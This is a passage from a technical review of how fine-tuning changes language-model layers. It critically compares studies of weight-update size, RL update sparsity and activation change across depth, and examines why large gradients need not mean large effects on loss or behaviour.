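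| Study | Model | Training data | Method | Measure | Where it was largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Cao and colleagues | BART base | One answer per edit | Fine-tuning with RMSProp | Normalised size of the update | Almost equal in all layers |
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B | 52,000 conversations | LoRA | Average norm of the weights | Embedding or output head |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 1,000 book passages | LoRA | Weights with significant updates | Lower layers |
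| Rahmati and colleagues | Llama 1B, 3B and 8B | Short factual answers in seven languages | Supervised fine-tuning | Average absolute change per weight | Late layers |

Ma et al. and Rahmati et al. may have reached opposite results because they studied different tasks. Ma et al. started from an instruction-tuned model and undid something that its earlier training had added, while Rahmati et al. started from pre-trained models, which had to learn to give a short answer in the right language. The large difference in model size could also explain the results.

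The training method may also matter. Pan and colleagues saw different patterns with LoRA and full fine-tuning in the same model on the same data, though their measure was questionable.

The choice between absolute and relative change could alone reverse a ranking of layers. Suppose an early layer's weights average 0.01 in size and change by 0.001, while a late layer's weights average 0.05 and change by 0.002. The late layer has the larger absolute change, but its relative change is 4%, compared with 10% for the early layer. Rahmati and colleagues use the absolute change, so their result doesn't show that the late layers changed most in proportion to their weights.

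Gradients alone also wouldn't predict the late-layer updates. Li and colleagues found that training on bare answers produces large gradients in the early layers' value matrices, and Rahmati and colleagues also trained on short answers. The two studies use different data, so this comparison is only suggestive. A direct test would be to train the same Llama model separately on the book passages and the factual questions, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning on each dataset, and report each layer's gradient norm and relative update for all four runs.

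### Do most weights stay still under reinforcement learning?

So far the question has been how far each layer moves. One can also ask how many of its weights move at all, and for reinforcement learning (RL) two studies give almost opposite answers. RL trains a model on rewards for its own responses instead of on fixed target texts. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, use the term broadly, and include methods such as DPO that learn from pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. They compared published models before and after such training, and computed the share of weights that stayed the same:

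update sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights / number of all weights)

Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged in the ten models of the main comparison. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps, 86.0% stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

These figures depend on what counts as a change. All the models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits, and Mukherjee and colleagues count two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001. The results for three of their models show how much that tolerance can matter:

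| Model and RL method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B (GRPO) | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus 7B (KTO) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B (PPO) | 80.8% | 52.5% |

More than a quarter of the PPO model's weights had therefore changed in their stored values, but by too little to count as changed. Mukherjee and colleagues report results at both tolerances for twelve models. More than 70% of the weights are unchanged in ten of these models at the looser tolerance, and in seven at the stricter one. One Mistral model, trained with a method called ORPO, has 53.2% of its weights unchanged even at the looser tolerance.

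Rounding hides other changes. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a stored weight of that size stays the same until training has moved it by about 0.00006. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 in their own runs. If no step is larger than the learning rate, the weight would need at least about 120 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. If the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, many that look unchanged will have moved a little. If it doesn't, rounding cancels each small step and the weight doesn't move. An unchanged weight doesn't imply a gradient of zero in either case.

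*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for three fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. Compared with the base model, 97.81% of the weights changed in the RL version, and 97.80% and 97.83% in the two supervised ones. The section with these results doesn't state the number format or how large a difference had to be to count as a change. If the comparison used 32-bit numbers and counted every difference, almost any weight with a nonzero gradient would count as changed, and a figure near 98% would be unsurprising. The share of weights that appear to change in the same training run could then vary greatly with the method of comparison.

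But precision doesn't explain everything in Bai and colleagues' results. They give the number of changed weights as 1.44 billion, which is about 10% of a 14-billion-parameter model, not 98%. An error in the exponent would explain that. It is harder to explain why the three models changed by nearly the same amount. By their description, supervised training used a learning rate 50 times that of RL for about the same number of steps, yet the total size of the change differs by less than 2% between the models. The share of changed normalisation weights is 55.23% in all three. The comparison may have picked up a difference common to all three models, for example because the reference model wasn't the exact one from which training started. Until someone repeats the comparison with a stated tolerance and format, the 98% figure is weak evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' finding.

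That finding isn't really specific to RL, however. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained a Qwen model by supervised fine-tuning on correct answers written by a model close to it, and 91.2% of its weights stayed the same. Only about 7% stayed the same when DPO used responses unlike the model's own. They conclude that sparsity arises mainly when the training data resemble what the model would already produce. The learning rate may also contribute, because under Adam it directly limits how far a weight can move, and published models were trained with different rates.

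To test whether the unchanged weights matter, they repeated two training runs with those weights frozen. The new models scored as well as the originals or better, for example 72.2% instead of 69.8% on a set of maths problems. In the DPO run, 94.0% of the weights matched the original result to within 0.00001, but that figure includes the frozen weights, which match automatically. If about a fifth of the weights were free to move, the 6% that differ make up nearly a third of them. The experiment is good evidence that the model doesn't need changes to the other weights, but weaker evidence that training must arrive at the same values.

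In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, almost every weight matrix had a similar share of unchanged weights, so this is not equivalent to training only some layers. The updates had a rank above 99% of the maximum in the four models tested, unlike LoRA's low-rank updates. A sparse change can still have full rank. For example, altering only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes one entry in 4,096, but the update can have the full rank of 4,096.

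The exception was the normalisation weights, which rescale the running state and hardly changed. Bai and colleagues also found fewer changes in these weights than elsewhere. Rounding may be partly responsible. Normalisation weights usually start pre-training at 1, and neighbouring bfloat16 values just above 1 are almost 0.008 apart. A weight still near 1 therefore has to move about 60 times as far as a weight of 0.02 before its stored value changes.

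Mukherjee and colleagues infer from the even spread of changed weights that reproducing a fully fine-tuned model requires updating all its layers. Counting changed weights doesn't establish this, because the count ignores how far each weight moved. Two layers in which 20% of the weights changed would look identical even if the weights in one had moved ten times as far.

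## Do later layers change more because of the model or the training?

Most studies that compare activations before and after fine-tuning find the largest representational change near the output, though studies of weight updates disagree about which layers change most. One explanation is that early layers do general work that every task needs, such as basic grammar, while late layers shape a particular kind of output, so a new task mainly requires changes to the late layers. The other explanation is that late layers receive larger updates because the training signal starts at the output and can shrink as it passes back through the earlier layers.

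In layer-restricted training, freezing the early layers does little harm if they have little to learn, but if they have something useful to learn and receive only tiny updates, freezing them makes a weakness of the training method permanent.

### The pattern in BERT

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and dependency parsing, which marks the grammatical links between words. To compare a layer before and after training, they computed the cosine similarity between the layer's activations for every pair of 5,000 tokens, in both the original and the fine-tuned model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means that the tokens are related to each other in the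 same way as before.

All three tasks changed the top layers most, but the changes reached different depths. For sentence pairs, the score was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. For question answering, the model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while for parsing it diverged from layer 4 or 5. Merchant and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, the top layers change most because gradients shrink on their way down to the lower layers. This can't be the whole cause, because a fixed rate of shrinkage would give all three tasks the same profile.

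They also found much larger changes on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences, so the measured pattern of change across layers depends partly on the input text. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) confirmed that the higher layers change more, but found that their representations keep a correlation above 0.5 with the originals, so fine-tuning adjusts even these representations rather than replacing them.

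### Two ways to compare activations

Billa tried to separate the two explanations with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. Most of the runs used nine small models, of 110 to 350 million parameters, and the rest used six models of 1.3 to 6.9 billion parameters to check whether the results held at larger scale. Most of the models are transformers, but two of the small ones, Mamba and RWKV, instead carry a compressed memory from token to token.

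Each comparison starts from two matrices, X from before training and Y from after. Each has one row for each of the 290 test inputs, which holds the activations at a given depth, averaged over the input's tokens. Billa subtracts the mean from every column and, for the Procrustes distance, scales both matrices to a Frobenius norm of 1. The distance is what remains after the best possible rotation R (which may include a reflection):

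Procrustes distance = min over R of ‖X − YR‖

It is 0 if the inputs keep the same arrangement up to a rotation, and √2, or about 1.41, if the two arrangements have nothing in common. The other measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA is 1 when two arrangements differ only by rotation and overall scale, and 0 when no column of X correlates with any column of Y. The representational change is therefore 1 − CKA.

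Ignoring rotations makes sense when comparing arrangements, but it can hide changes that affect behaviour. The next layer's weights apply to particular coordinates, so a rotation that leaves both measures at zero can still alter the model's output if the next layer doesn't change to match.

Billa measures the change at seven depths in every run and fits a straight line to each run's results. A slope of 0.265 means the fitted change rises by 0.265 from the bottom of the network to the top.

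### 189 positive slopes out of 190

Under ordinary training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs by both measures. Those runs cover 38 combinations of a model and a training objective, each trained in five ways:

- with a learning rate that falls by 5% per layer from top to bottom, which is the study's "standard" condition
- with the same learning rate in every layer
- with LoRA
- with the normalisation weights frozen
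- with the lower half of the layers frozen

Two of these conditions partly build in the result. With the falling rate, the bottom layer of a 12-layer model learns at about 57% of the top layer's rate, and freezing the lower half prevents most of the change there. Together they account for 76 of the 190 runs. The fairest check is the condition with the same learning rate in every layer. The table below compares it with the standard condition and with the equal-step control described in the next part. The comparison uses each model's own pre-training objective, which is predicting masked words for BERT and the next token for the others. The uniform-rate slopes come from fitting the same line to the depth profiles in Billa's appendix.

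| Model | How attention and MLP combine | Slope, lower rates for early layers | Slope, same rate everywhere | Slope, equal relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | In sequence | 0.265 | 0.257 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | In sequence | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | In sequence | 0.513 | 0.523 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | In parallel | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | In parallel | 0.272 | 0.267 | 0.160 |

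The learning-rate schedule didn't create the pattern in this case, but it did matter in some others. For example, CodeGen was trained with SimCSE, which teaches a model to give similar vectors to two noisy copies of a sentence. With a uniform learning rate, CodeGen's slope fell from 0.40 to about 0.15.

The slope can also be positive when change peaks before the output. In 13 of the 40 ordinary runs on Pythia and CodeGen, the Procrustes distance was largest before the final state. When Pythia was trained on next-token prediction with frozen normalisation weights, the change was 0.64 a quarter of the way up and 0.29 at the top, but the fitted line still rises.

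How strongly the change concentrates at the top depends on the measure. For OPT-125m, Billa reports that the final state has 100% of the total change across the seven depths, as measured by CKA. By Procrustes distance, its share in the standard next-token run is 56%. CKA gives extra weight to directions with large variance, so a few very large activations can mask changes in all the others. The 100% figure alone is therefore not a good reason to train only OPT's last layer.

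### What happens when every layer takes equal steps

The control is simple. After each optimiser step, Billa keeps the direction of every layer's update but changes its length:

new step = old step × 0.001 × ‖W‖ / ‖old step‖

Every layer then moves by 0.1% of the norm of its own weights. If late layers change more only because they take larger steps, the slope should disappear.

The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases for BERT, OPT and GPT-2, where the MLP works on the output of attention, compared with only 2 of 8 for Pythia and CodeGen, where attention and the MLP take the same input. The training objective mattered as well. Among the four models that generate text, the slope stayed positive in 7 of 8 cases for next-token prediction and a related task of filling in missing spans, but in only 2 of 8 for SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which both train sentence vectors directly.

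These counts are inconsistent about one result, Pythia's slope of +0.018 for filling in spans. The 7 of 8 includes it as positive, but the 2 of 8 for Pythia and CodeGen does not. Counting by sign alone would change the 2 of 8 to 3 of 8.

The difference between the two designs did not hold in larger models. For next-token prediction under the control, Pythia's slope rose from zero at 160 million parameters to +0.265 at 1.4 billion, while OPT's fell from +0.296 at 125 million to +0.099 at 1.3 billion. One model of each design at each size is too few to establish a trend, but the results show that parallel designs don't always lose the slope.

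Billa concludes that later layers change more partly because of larger updates and partly because of the model's own structure. It's reasonable to reject the simplest explanation, that step size accounts for the whole pattern, but it's harder to say how much each factor contributes.

Late layers could still receive larger total updates under the control, because it fixes the length of each step but not how consistently a layer's steps point the same way. Over the larger models' 15,625 steps, a layer could end up about 12.5% of its original norm away from its starting weights if the step directions were random, or more than fifteen times its original norm away if they were all the same. The training runs also used a variant of Adam, which already removes much of the gradient's scale, so the control does not compare raw gradients with equalized ones.

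**The control can amplify noise.** A layer with almost no gradient takes tiny steps in ordinary training, and their direction may be mostly random. The control enlarges those steps to match those of other layers. Billa proposes that this is why the slope disappears for SimCSE in models that generate text. OPT-125m is the clearest example. Its Procrustes distance near the bottom of the network rose from 0.009 in ordinary training to 1.19 under the control, not far from the maximum of 1.41. A negative slope in such a run mostly indicates that the control has scrambled the early layers, and it reveals little about how they would change in response to a clear signal.

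**The controlled runs changed the models more.** Billa chose the value 0.001 to produce about as much representational change as ordinary training. But for Pythia-160m on next-token prediction, the distance at 40% depth was 0.956 with the control and 0.088 without it. The controlled run's slope of zero is also misleading, because the change rises from 0.37 near the bottom to 0.96 and then falls to 0.48 at the top, and a straight line fitted to that rise and fall is level.

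**Each case was run only once under the control.** The SimCSE slope for Pythia-160m in that run was −0.106. In ordinary training, the same slope varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.136, so the sign of the controlled result could easily depend on the seed.

### Does a remaining slope show that layers have different roles?

Even a perfect control would not rule out a third explanation, that later layers amplify changes from earlier ones, as the last layer of the toy network did. This amplification could produce a slope even if the updates were equal and the layers did not differ in function.

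One could test this by giving every layer a random change of the same relative size, without training, and measuring the profile. If that profile rose as steeply as the one after training, the layers' roles would not be needed to explain the remaining slope.

Some evidence suggests that late layers add change of their own, beyond what they inherit from earlier layers. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, at sizes that include 2 and 27 billion parameters. At each layer, it computes the cosine similarities between the representations of 171 emotions, then defines the change as 1 minus the correlation between the two versions' similarities. At every size, the change is larger in the middle third of the layers than in the early third, and largest in the late third.

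The study also examines the direction of the activation shifts. Shifts correlate at 0.53 to 0.65 within the early part of the network and within the late part, but the correlation between the two parts is close to zero. This correlation should be higher if later layers only passed on or enlarged earlier shifts in the same directions. Later layers could still transform an early shift into a different one, so the result weakens the third explanation but doesn't rule it out.

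Billa's experiments all used Wikipedia sentences and didn't include instruction tuning. Training a language model to predict the next token of Wikipedia is close to more pre-training, so the results may not show much about teaching a model to follow instructions or refuse requests. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. The two versions produce similar activations at all depths when they process web text, but much less similar ones in the later layers when the prompts test instruction-following. The late change is therefore present in a larger, instruction-tuned model, though it depends on the input, as it did in BERT. The study also notes that Gemma's developers may have trained only the later layers, so the comparison can't show whether the late change comes from those layers'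 role in the model or from how it was trained.

How much the later layers change also depends on how much the model still has to learn, as well as on its architecture and the size of its updates. Billa measured how far each objective's gradient at the last layer differed from that of the pre-training objective before any fine-tuning. In eight of the nine small models, a greater difference went with a steeper slope. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) also supports this. When models were fine-tuned for coding, the representations of those that had already gone through an intermediate stage of training on code changed less than those of models that had skipped it, especially in the final layer. Both groups ended up with similar representations.

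### Large changes and important changes

These results do not show that the late layers' updates cause most of the change in the model's output. An update of 0.1% may barely affect the output in one layer but change it greatly in another. Billa acknowledges this limitation of the control and suggests equalising the updates' effect on the model's predictions instead, which would require more computation.

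*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) compares the size of each layer's weight change with the model's gain in accuracy across many fine-tuned models. The correlation is strongest in the middle layers, about 60% of the way to the output. This doesn't prove that those changes caused the gains, since a third factor such as the training data could affect both. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the layers that change most matter most.

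Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether the layers that change most are also the most important for the task. They studied four models, the largest being Llama-2-7B. After full fine-tuning, they estimated how much each connection between a model's parts contributes to the task, using gradients to approximate the effect of corrupting it. They then checked the selected connections by replacing their activations. The important parts clustered in certain layers, but these were largely unrelated to the layers whose representations had changed most.

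*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) restores the original weights in a layer and its neighbours after fine-tuning, and measures how much the test loss rises. A layer is "critical" if the loss rises a lot. The critical layers are in the middle of the network, which need not contradict Billa's results, because the two studies address different questions. For the same starting model, different fine-tuning datasets give similar rankings of the layers.

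The study then tries to predict the critical layers before any fine-tuning. For each layer, it averages the CKA between that layer's activations and those of its neighbours in the unmodified model. A low average means the representation changes quickly around that layer. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, this happens between layers 8 and 14, with little change after layer 15, and the most critical layers are also near the middle. The prediction is much weaker for the base version of the model, so the method may not work equally well before and after a model is trained to chat.

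Both studies use CKA, but Billa compares the same layer before and after training, while the critical-layer study compares different layers of one model before fine-tuning. Their results don't conflict, because a middle layer's update can be responsible for most of the improvement in loss while the state changes most near the output, as in the toy network. The ranking of critical layers stays similar across datasets, which supports the idea that a model's own structure helps determine where useful updates occur. But restoring old weights in the middle also gives later layers inputs they no longer fit, which may cause some of the rise in loss. Running the same test on Billa's models, with and without equal steps, would show whether step size affects which layers are critical.

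## Why is a large gradient not a large effect?

Under strict enough conditions, a layer's gradient does predict how training that layer will change the loss. If the layer's weights change by a small amount Δw, the loss changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ g · Δw

where g is the layer's gradient. The dot product multiplies each slope by the change in its weight and adds up the results. In plain gradient descent Δw is −ηg, so the loss falls by η‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the Frobenius norm.

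Liu and Litman write, in explaining how they choose which layers to train, that layers with high gradient norms "suggest large weight updates" and so help to lower the loss quickly. That inference can fail for six separate reasons, and correcting for one often leaves the others in place.

### Adam's steps hardly depend on gradient size

The size of the gradient cancels out on Adam's first step, as it does with RMSProp. With the default α of 0.001, weights with gradients of 10 and 0.1 both move by 0.001. Kingma and Ba point out that the same cancellation happens at every later step, so multiplying all of a weight's gradients by a constant doesn't change its steps.

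The first weight's step still lowers the loss more, by about 0.01 compared with 0.0001, because the loss changes more steeply with that weight. Under Adam, a large gradient therefore implies a larger immediate fall in the loss, but the difference here is a hundredfold, whereas under plain gradient descent it would be ten-thousandfold.

The right norm also depends on the optimiser. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) relates Adam to sign descent, in which every weight moves by the same amount and the gradient sets only the direction. The loss then falls in proportion to the sum of the absolute slopes. If one layer has 100 slopes of 1, and another has one slope of 10 and 99 of zero, both have a Frobenius norm of 10, but sign descent lowers the loss ten times as much through the first.

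The nuclear norm in Li and colleagues' gradient curves fits yet another update rule, one that limits the update's largest singular value. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) derives that the greatest first-order fall in the loss under this rule is the limit times the gradient's nuclear norm. The optimiser Shampoo is close to this rule, so the curves would predict the first fall in the loss better for Shampoo than for Adam.

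Some optimisers make the size of each layer's update independent of its gradient norm. As *LionVote* (2026) describes it, LARS multiplies each layer's learning rate by the ratio of its weight norm to its gradient norm, and LAMB applies the same idea to Adam. Every layer then moves by the same fraction of its own weight norm, much as in Billa's equal-step control.

Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, can make weight changes depend on gradient size again. If Adam also divides this pull by gradient size, the pull is 100 times weaker for gradients around 10 than for gradients around 0.1. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) argues that layers then settle into different balances between weight size and gradient size. AdamW, a widely used variant, avoids this problem by applying the pull separately. The argument is about where long training runs settle,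 so it may matter little in a short fine-tuning run.

### Two weights that can do the same job

Take a model with two weights, f(x) = abx, where a = 10 and b = 0.1. For an input of 1 the output is 1. If the target is 2 and the loss is ½(f − 2)², the gradient for a is −0.1 and the gradient for b is −10. Yet doubling either weight alone, a to 20 or b to 0.2, brings the loss to zero. The gradient for b is larger only because it is proportional to a, which is large.

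How much each weight achieves in one step depends on the rule that sets the step:

| Rule for the step | New a | Output if only a changes | New b | Output if only b changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, η = 0.001 | 10.0001 | 1.00001 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| First step of Adam, α = 0.001 | 10.001 | 1.0001 | 0.101 | 1.01 |
| 0.1% of the weight | 10.01 | 1.001 | 0.1001 | 1.001 |

One common correction divides the gradient by the weight, and *GEM* (2025) uses this ratio in scoring layers. In the example, the ratio is 0.01 for a and 100 for b, so the gap between them widens from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000. Under plain gradient descent, a weight's relative update is η times this ratio, but the ratio doesn't measure how much changing the weight could improve the output.

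Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives −1 for both. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, prove that this product is the right first-order quantity for proportional changes. If every weight w changes to w(1 + ε), with its own small ε, then

ΔL ≈ Σ ε · w · ∂L/∂w

In the example, raising either weight by 1% lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.490, as the product predicts.

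The same ambiguity exists in transformers. Multiplying a layer's value matrix (and its bias, if it has one) by 10 and dividing the output matrix by 10 doesn't change what the model computes, because only a weighted average comes between them. But the value matrix's gradient shrinks tenfold and the output matrix's gradient grows tenfold. The gradient norm of a single matrix therefore depends partly on how pre-training happened to divide the scale between the two.

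Datta and colleagues also tested their product by setting weights to zero. In LLaMA3.2-3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights with extreme scores, roughly one in two million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of their tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size or gradient alone did less damage. But setting a weight to zero is a 100% change, far outside the range where a first-order estimate is reliable, and a weight the model needs isn't necessarily a good one to train. The ranking of layers also depended on how they summarised the scores. Most of the extreme weights were in the last layers, but average scores were typically higher in the early and middle layers.

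### Steep slopes that soon level out

The first-order estimate assumes that the slope stays constant as the weight moves. A second-order estimate adds the curvature h, which is how quickly the slope itself changes. If the weight moves a distance s downhill, the loss falls by

g · s − ½h · s²

The fall is greatest at s = g/h, where it equals g²/(2h).

In a direction with a slope of 10 and a curvature of 100, the loss is lowest at a distance of 0.1, where it has fallen by 0.5. In a direction with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 0.5, it is lowest at a distance of 2, where it has fallen by 1. A short step of 0.01 therefore lowers the loss much more in the steeper direction (0.095 compared with 0.010), but moving to the lowest point in each direction lowers it only half as much in the steeper one.

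The weights a and b have curvatures of 0.01 and 100. The formula g²/(2h) gives 0.5 for both, which is the amount by which changing either weight can reduce the loss, so the second-order estimate also corrects for scale. But the estimate is hard to compute for a layer with many weights, because the curvature becomes a matrix H and the estimate becomes ½gᵀH⁻¹g. A single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix would need a curvature matrix with about 280 trillion entries.

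### Gradients that cancel

Each training example has its own gradient for a weight. Suppose two examples give gradients of +3 and −3. Their average size is 3, but the average gradient is 0, so a small change to the weight lowers the loss on one example by about as much as it raises the loss on the other. If both examples give a second weight a gradient of +1, the average size is only 1, but training can lower the loss on both examples by changing that weight.

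Scores that average gradient sizes would rank the first weight higher. *Aletheia* (2026), a method for choosing where to place LoRA matrices, computes a gradient norm for each of five batches and adds the norms, so gradients from different batches can't cancel. Noise inflates such a score. If a weight's gradient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 across examples, its average over a batch of 16 has a typical size of about 2.7, mostly because of noise.

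Adam, by contrast, takes smaller steps when a weight's gradients cancel out over time. Its steps depend on m/√v, where m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Kingma and Ba call this ratio the signal-to-noise ratio. If a weight's gradient alternates between +3 and −3, the steps shrink to about 5% of the learning rate α with the default settings.

### Layer size and depth

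The Frobenius norm of a gradient grows with the number of weights even if the typical slope stays the same. If every slope is 0.01, a layer with 10,000 weights has a gradient norm of 1 and a layer with 1,000,000 weights has a norm of 10. Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of weights makes the two equal. Dividing by the number of weights overcorrects and gives the smaller layer a score ten times as high. *GRASS* (2026), a method that selects layers to train by their gradients, normalises by the number of parameters. This doesn't affect comparisons between transformer layers of identical size, but it could affect comparisons with the embedding or the output head.

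Depth affects a layer's gradient norm because backpropagation rescales the signal at every layer it passes through. If each layer enlarged the signal by 10%, it would be 17 times as large after 30 layers, regardless of what the lower layers do.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradient norms with the effect of removing parts of a model. It used tiny four-layer transformers trained to reverse or sort short lists of numbers. In the sorting models, the gradient norms of the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention part, all the same size here) averaged 0.139, 0.172, 0.093 and 0.052 from the first layer to the last. Ye then replaced the output of each head and each MLP with its average, and measured how much accuracy fell on lists longer than those in training.

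For reversal, the ranking by gradient norm agreed fairly well with the ranking by lost accuracy, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.72. For sorting, the average was 0.27, and individual training runs ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. The gradient ranking tended to place heads in the second layer too high and heads in the last layer too low. Removing a component differs from fine-tuning it, so these correlations don't show how well gradients would predict which layers are useful to train.

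Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on several tasks in sequence and froze the most important 1% of each model's weights to reduce forgetting. They scored each weight's importance with a running average of its squared gradients. They then rescaled the scores within each layer to run from 0 to 1, so that layers with generally large gradients would not dominate the ranking.

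For LLaMA-3-8B, this method reached an average score of 7.98 on a ten-point scale across five tasks. Ranking the raw scores gave 7.71, and freezing a fixed share of every layer gave 7.82. The benefit of rescaling is less certain than it appears from these figures, because a version without it scored 7.83 in another comparison.

Lin and colleagues freeze the weights with the largest squared gradients, while Liu and Litman train the layers with the largest gradient norms. There are reasons for both choices. Near a minimum of the loss, average squared gradients approximate the curvature, so changing a weight with a high average would raise the loss sharply. Far from a minimum, a large gradient can mean that there is still much to learn. We can't tell which case applies from the size of the gradient.

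The set of frozen weights also changed during training. Lin and colleagues measured its Jaccard overlap with the initial set, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. For LLaMA-3-8B, the overlap fell from 78.3% a quarter of the way through training to 44.7% at the end. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 44.7% means that they share about 62% of their weights, so training replaced about 38% of the initial set, whereas Lin and colleagues conclude that it replaced more than half. The tasks also changed during the run, so a ranking of whole layers on a single task could be much steadier.

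### The loss is not the behaviour

Better estimates of the training loss still don't measure the model's behaviour on other prompts. Suppose the behaviour is refusing a dangerous request, measured by the log-probability of a refusal, and let b be the gradient of that measure. A small step of plain gradient descent changes the measure by −η b · g. This change depends on whether b and g point in related directions, which can't be determined from the size of g.

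For example, layers A and B each have two weights. In layer A, the training gradient is (4, 0) and the gradient of the refusal measure is (0, 5). In layer B, they are (1, 0) and (5, 0). With η = 0.01, the update to layer A leaves the refusal measure unchanged, and the update to layer B lowers it by 0.05. Layer B causes the entire change, although its training gradient has a quarter of the norm of layer A's.

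One can compute b directly from prompts that test the behaviour, but the estimate again holds only for a small step. Loss and behaviour can diverge even on the training prompts. If the first token of a 200-token response determines whether the model refuses, it still counts for only 1/200 of the loss on that response.

### Correcting the gradient for the activations

Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive a correction for scale and curvature from a layer's activations. They consider an adapter, a small trainable addition such as a pair of LoRA matrices, in one layer of a frozen model. In the simplest case it reads a list of features φ from the layer's activations and produces the weighted sum θᵀφ. Let r be the correction that it should ideally produce for each input. The loss is half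 the mean squared error:

R(θ) = ½ · mean of (θᵀφ − r)²

Expanding the square gives

R(θ) = ½θᵀΣθ − θᵀc + constant

Σ is the mean of φφᵀ and c is the mean of φr. Xu and colleagues call Σ the feature covariance, although the formula doesn't subtract the features' means. The loss reduction then follows in three steps:

1. The adapter starts at θ = 0, where the gradient g is −c.
2. The loss is lowest where its slope, Σθ − c, is zero. The best weights are therefore θ* = Σ⁻¹c = −Σ⁻¹g.
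3. Putting θ* back into the loss gives a reduction of ½gᵀΣ⁻¹g.

This is the earlier formula g²/(2h), with Σ as the curvature. Xu and colleagues state in their theorem that gᵀΣ⁻¹g is the norm of the best correction the layer can make, but their proof shows that it is the squared norm, the mean of (θ*ᵀφ)². The loss reduction is half of this squared norm. The slip doesn't change how layers rank, because squaring norms preserves their order.

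If a layer has two uncorrelated features with mean squares of 100 and 0.01, and its gradient is (1, 0.1), the possible reduction is ½(1/100 + 0.01/0.01) = 0.505. Almost all of it comes from the feature with the smaller gradient.

For real models, Xu and colleagues use a simpler score, which they call the resnorm:

resnorm = mean gradient norm per example / √(mean of ‖φ‖²)

The resnorm score replaces the matrix Σ with a single number for the overall strength of the activations. For the two-feature layer, half the squared resnorm is about 0.005, a hundredth of the true reduction, because the strong feature dominates that number and obscures the weak one. The score also uses the gradient of the whole model's loss, while the theorem concerns a squared error at the layer itself. It averages the gradient norms of separate examples, which can't cancel, whereas the algorithm in the paper's appendix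 takes the norm of a single gradient for the whole test set, so the two versions could rank layers differently.

### Why a high resnorm is not enough

Xu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium and Large, resnorm falls steadily from the first layer to the last while the activations grow stronger. This held on all three of their text-generation tasks. Choosing layers by resnorm alone would always favour the early ones. But the activations of those layers vary mainly along a few directions, which makes the possible improvement hard to reach.

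The two-feature layer shows why. Its best weights are −0.01 and −10. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent reaches the first weight in one step but moves the second less than 10% of the way in 1,000 steps. Raising the learning rate above 0.02 would make the first weight diverge. Adam handles such differences better, but at a learning rate of 0.001 it would still need about 10,000 steps to reach the second weight. Noise adds to the problem, because an error of a given size in c increases the loss 10,000 times as much along the weak feature as along the strong one.

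Xu and colleagues then trained LoRA matrices in four layers at a time and scored the models' texts with CIDEr, which measures overlap with reference texts. Across two models and three tasks, the four layers with the highest resnorm beat four randomly chosen layers in only one of six comparisons. Layers with intermediate resnorm did best in four comparisons, and evenly spaced layers did best in the other two.

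They report that middling layers improved results on WebNLG, one of the tasks, by 111% for the medium model and 74% for the large one. Those gains are over the four layers with the lowest resnorm, which did worst in every comparison. Over random layers, the gains were 11% and 1%.

### Layers that duplicate or support each other

A layer's usefulness also depends on which other layers train. For a set of layers S, the best second-order loss reduction is ½g_SᵀH_SS⁻¹g_S, where the curvature matrix now has entries that link one layer to another. Suppose two layers have one weight each and a curvature of 1 each:

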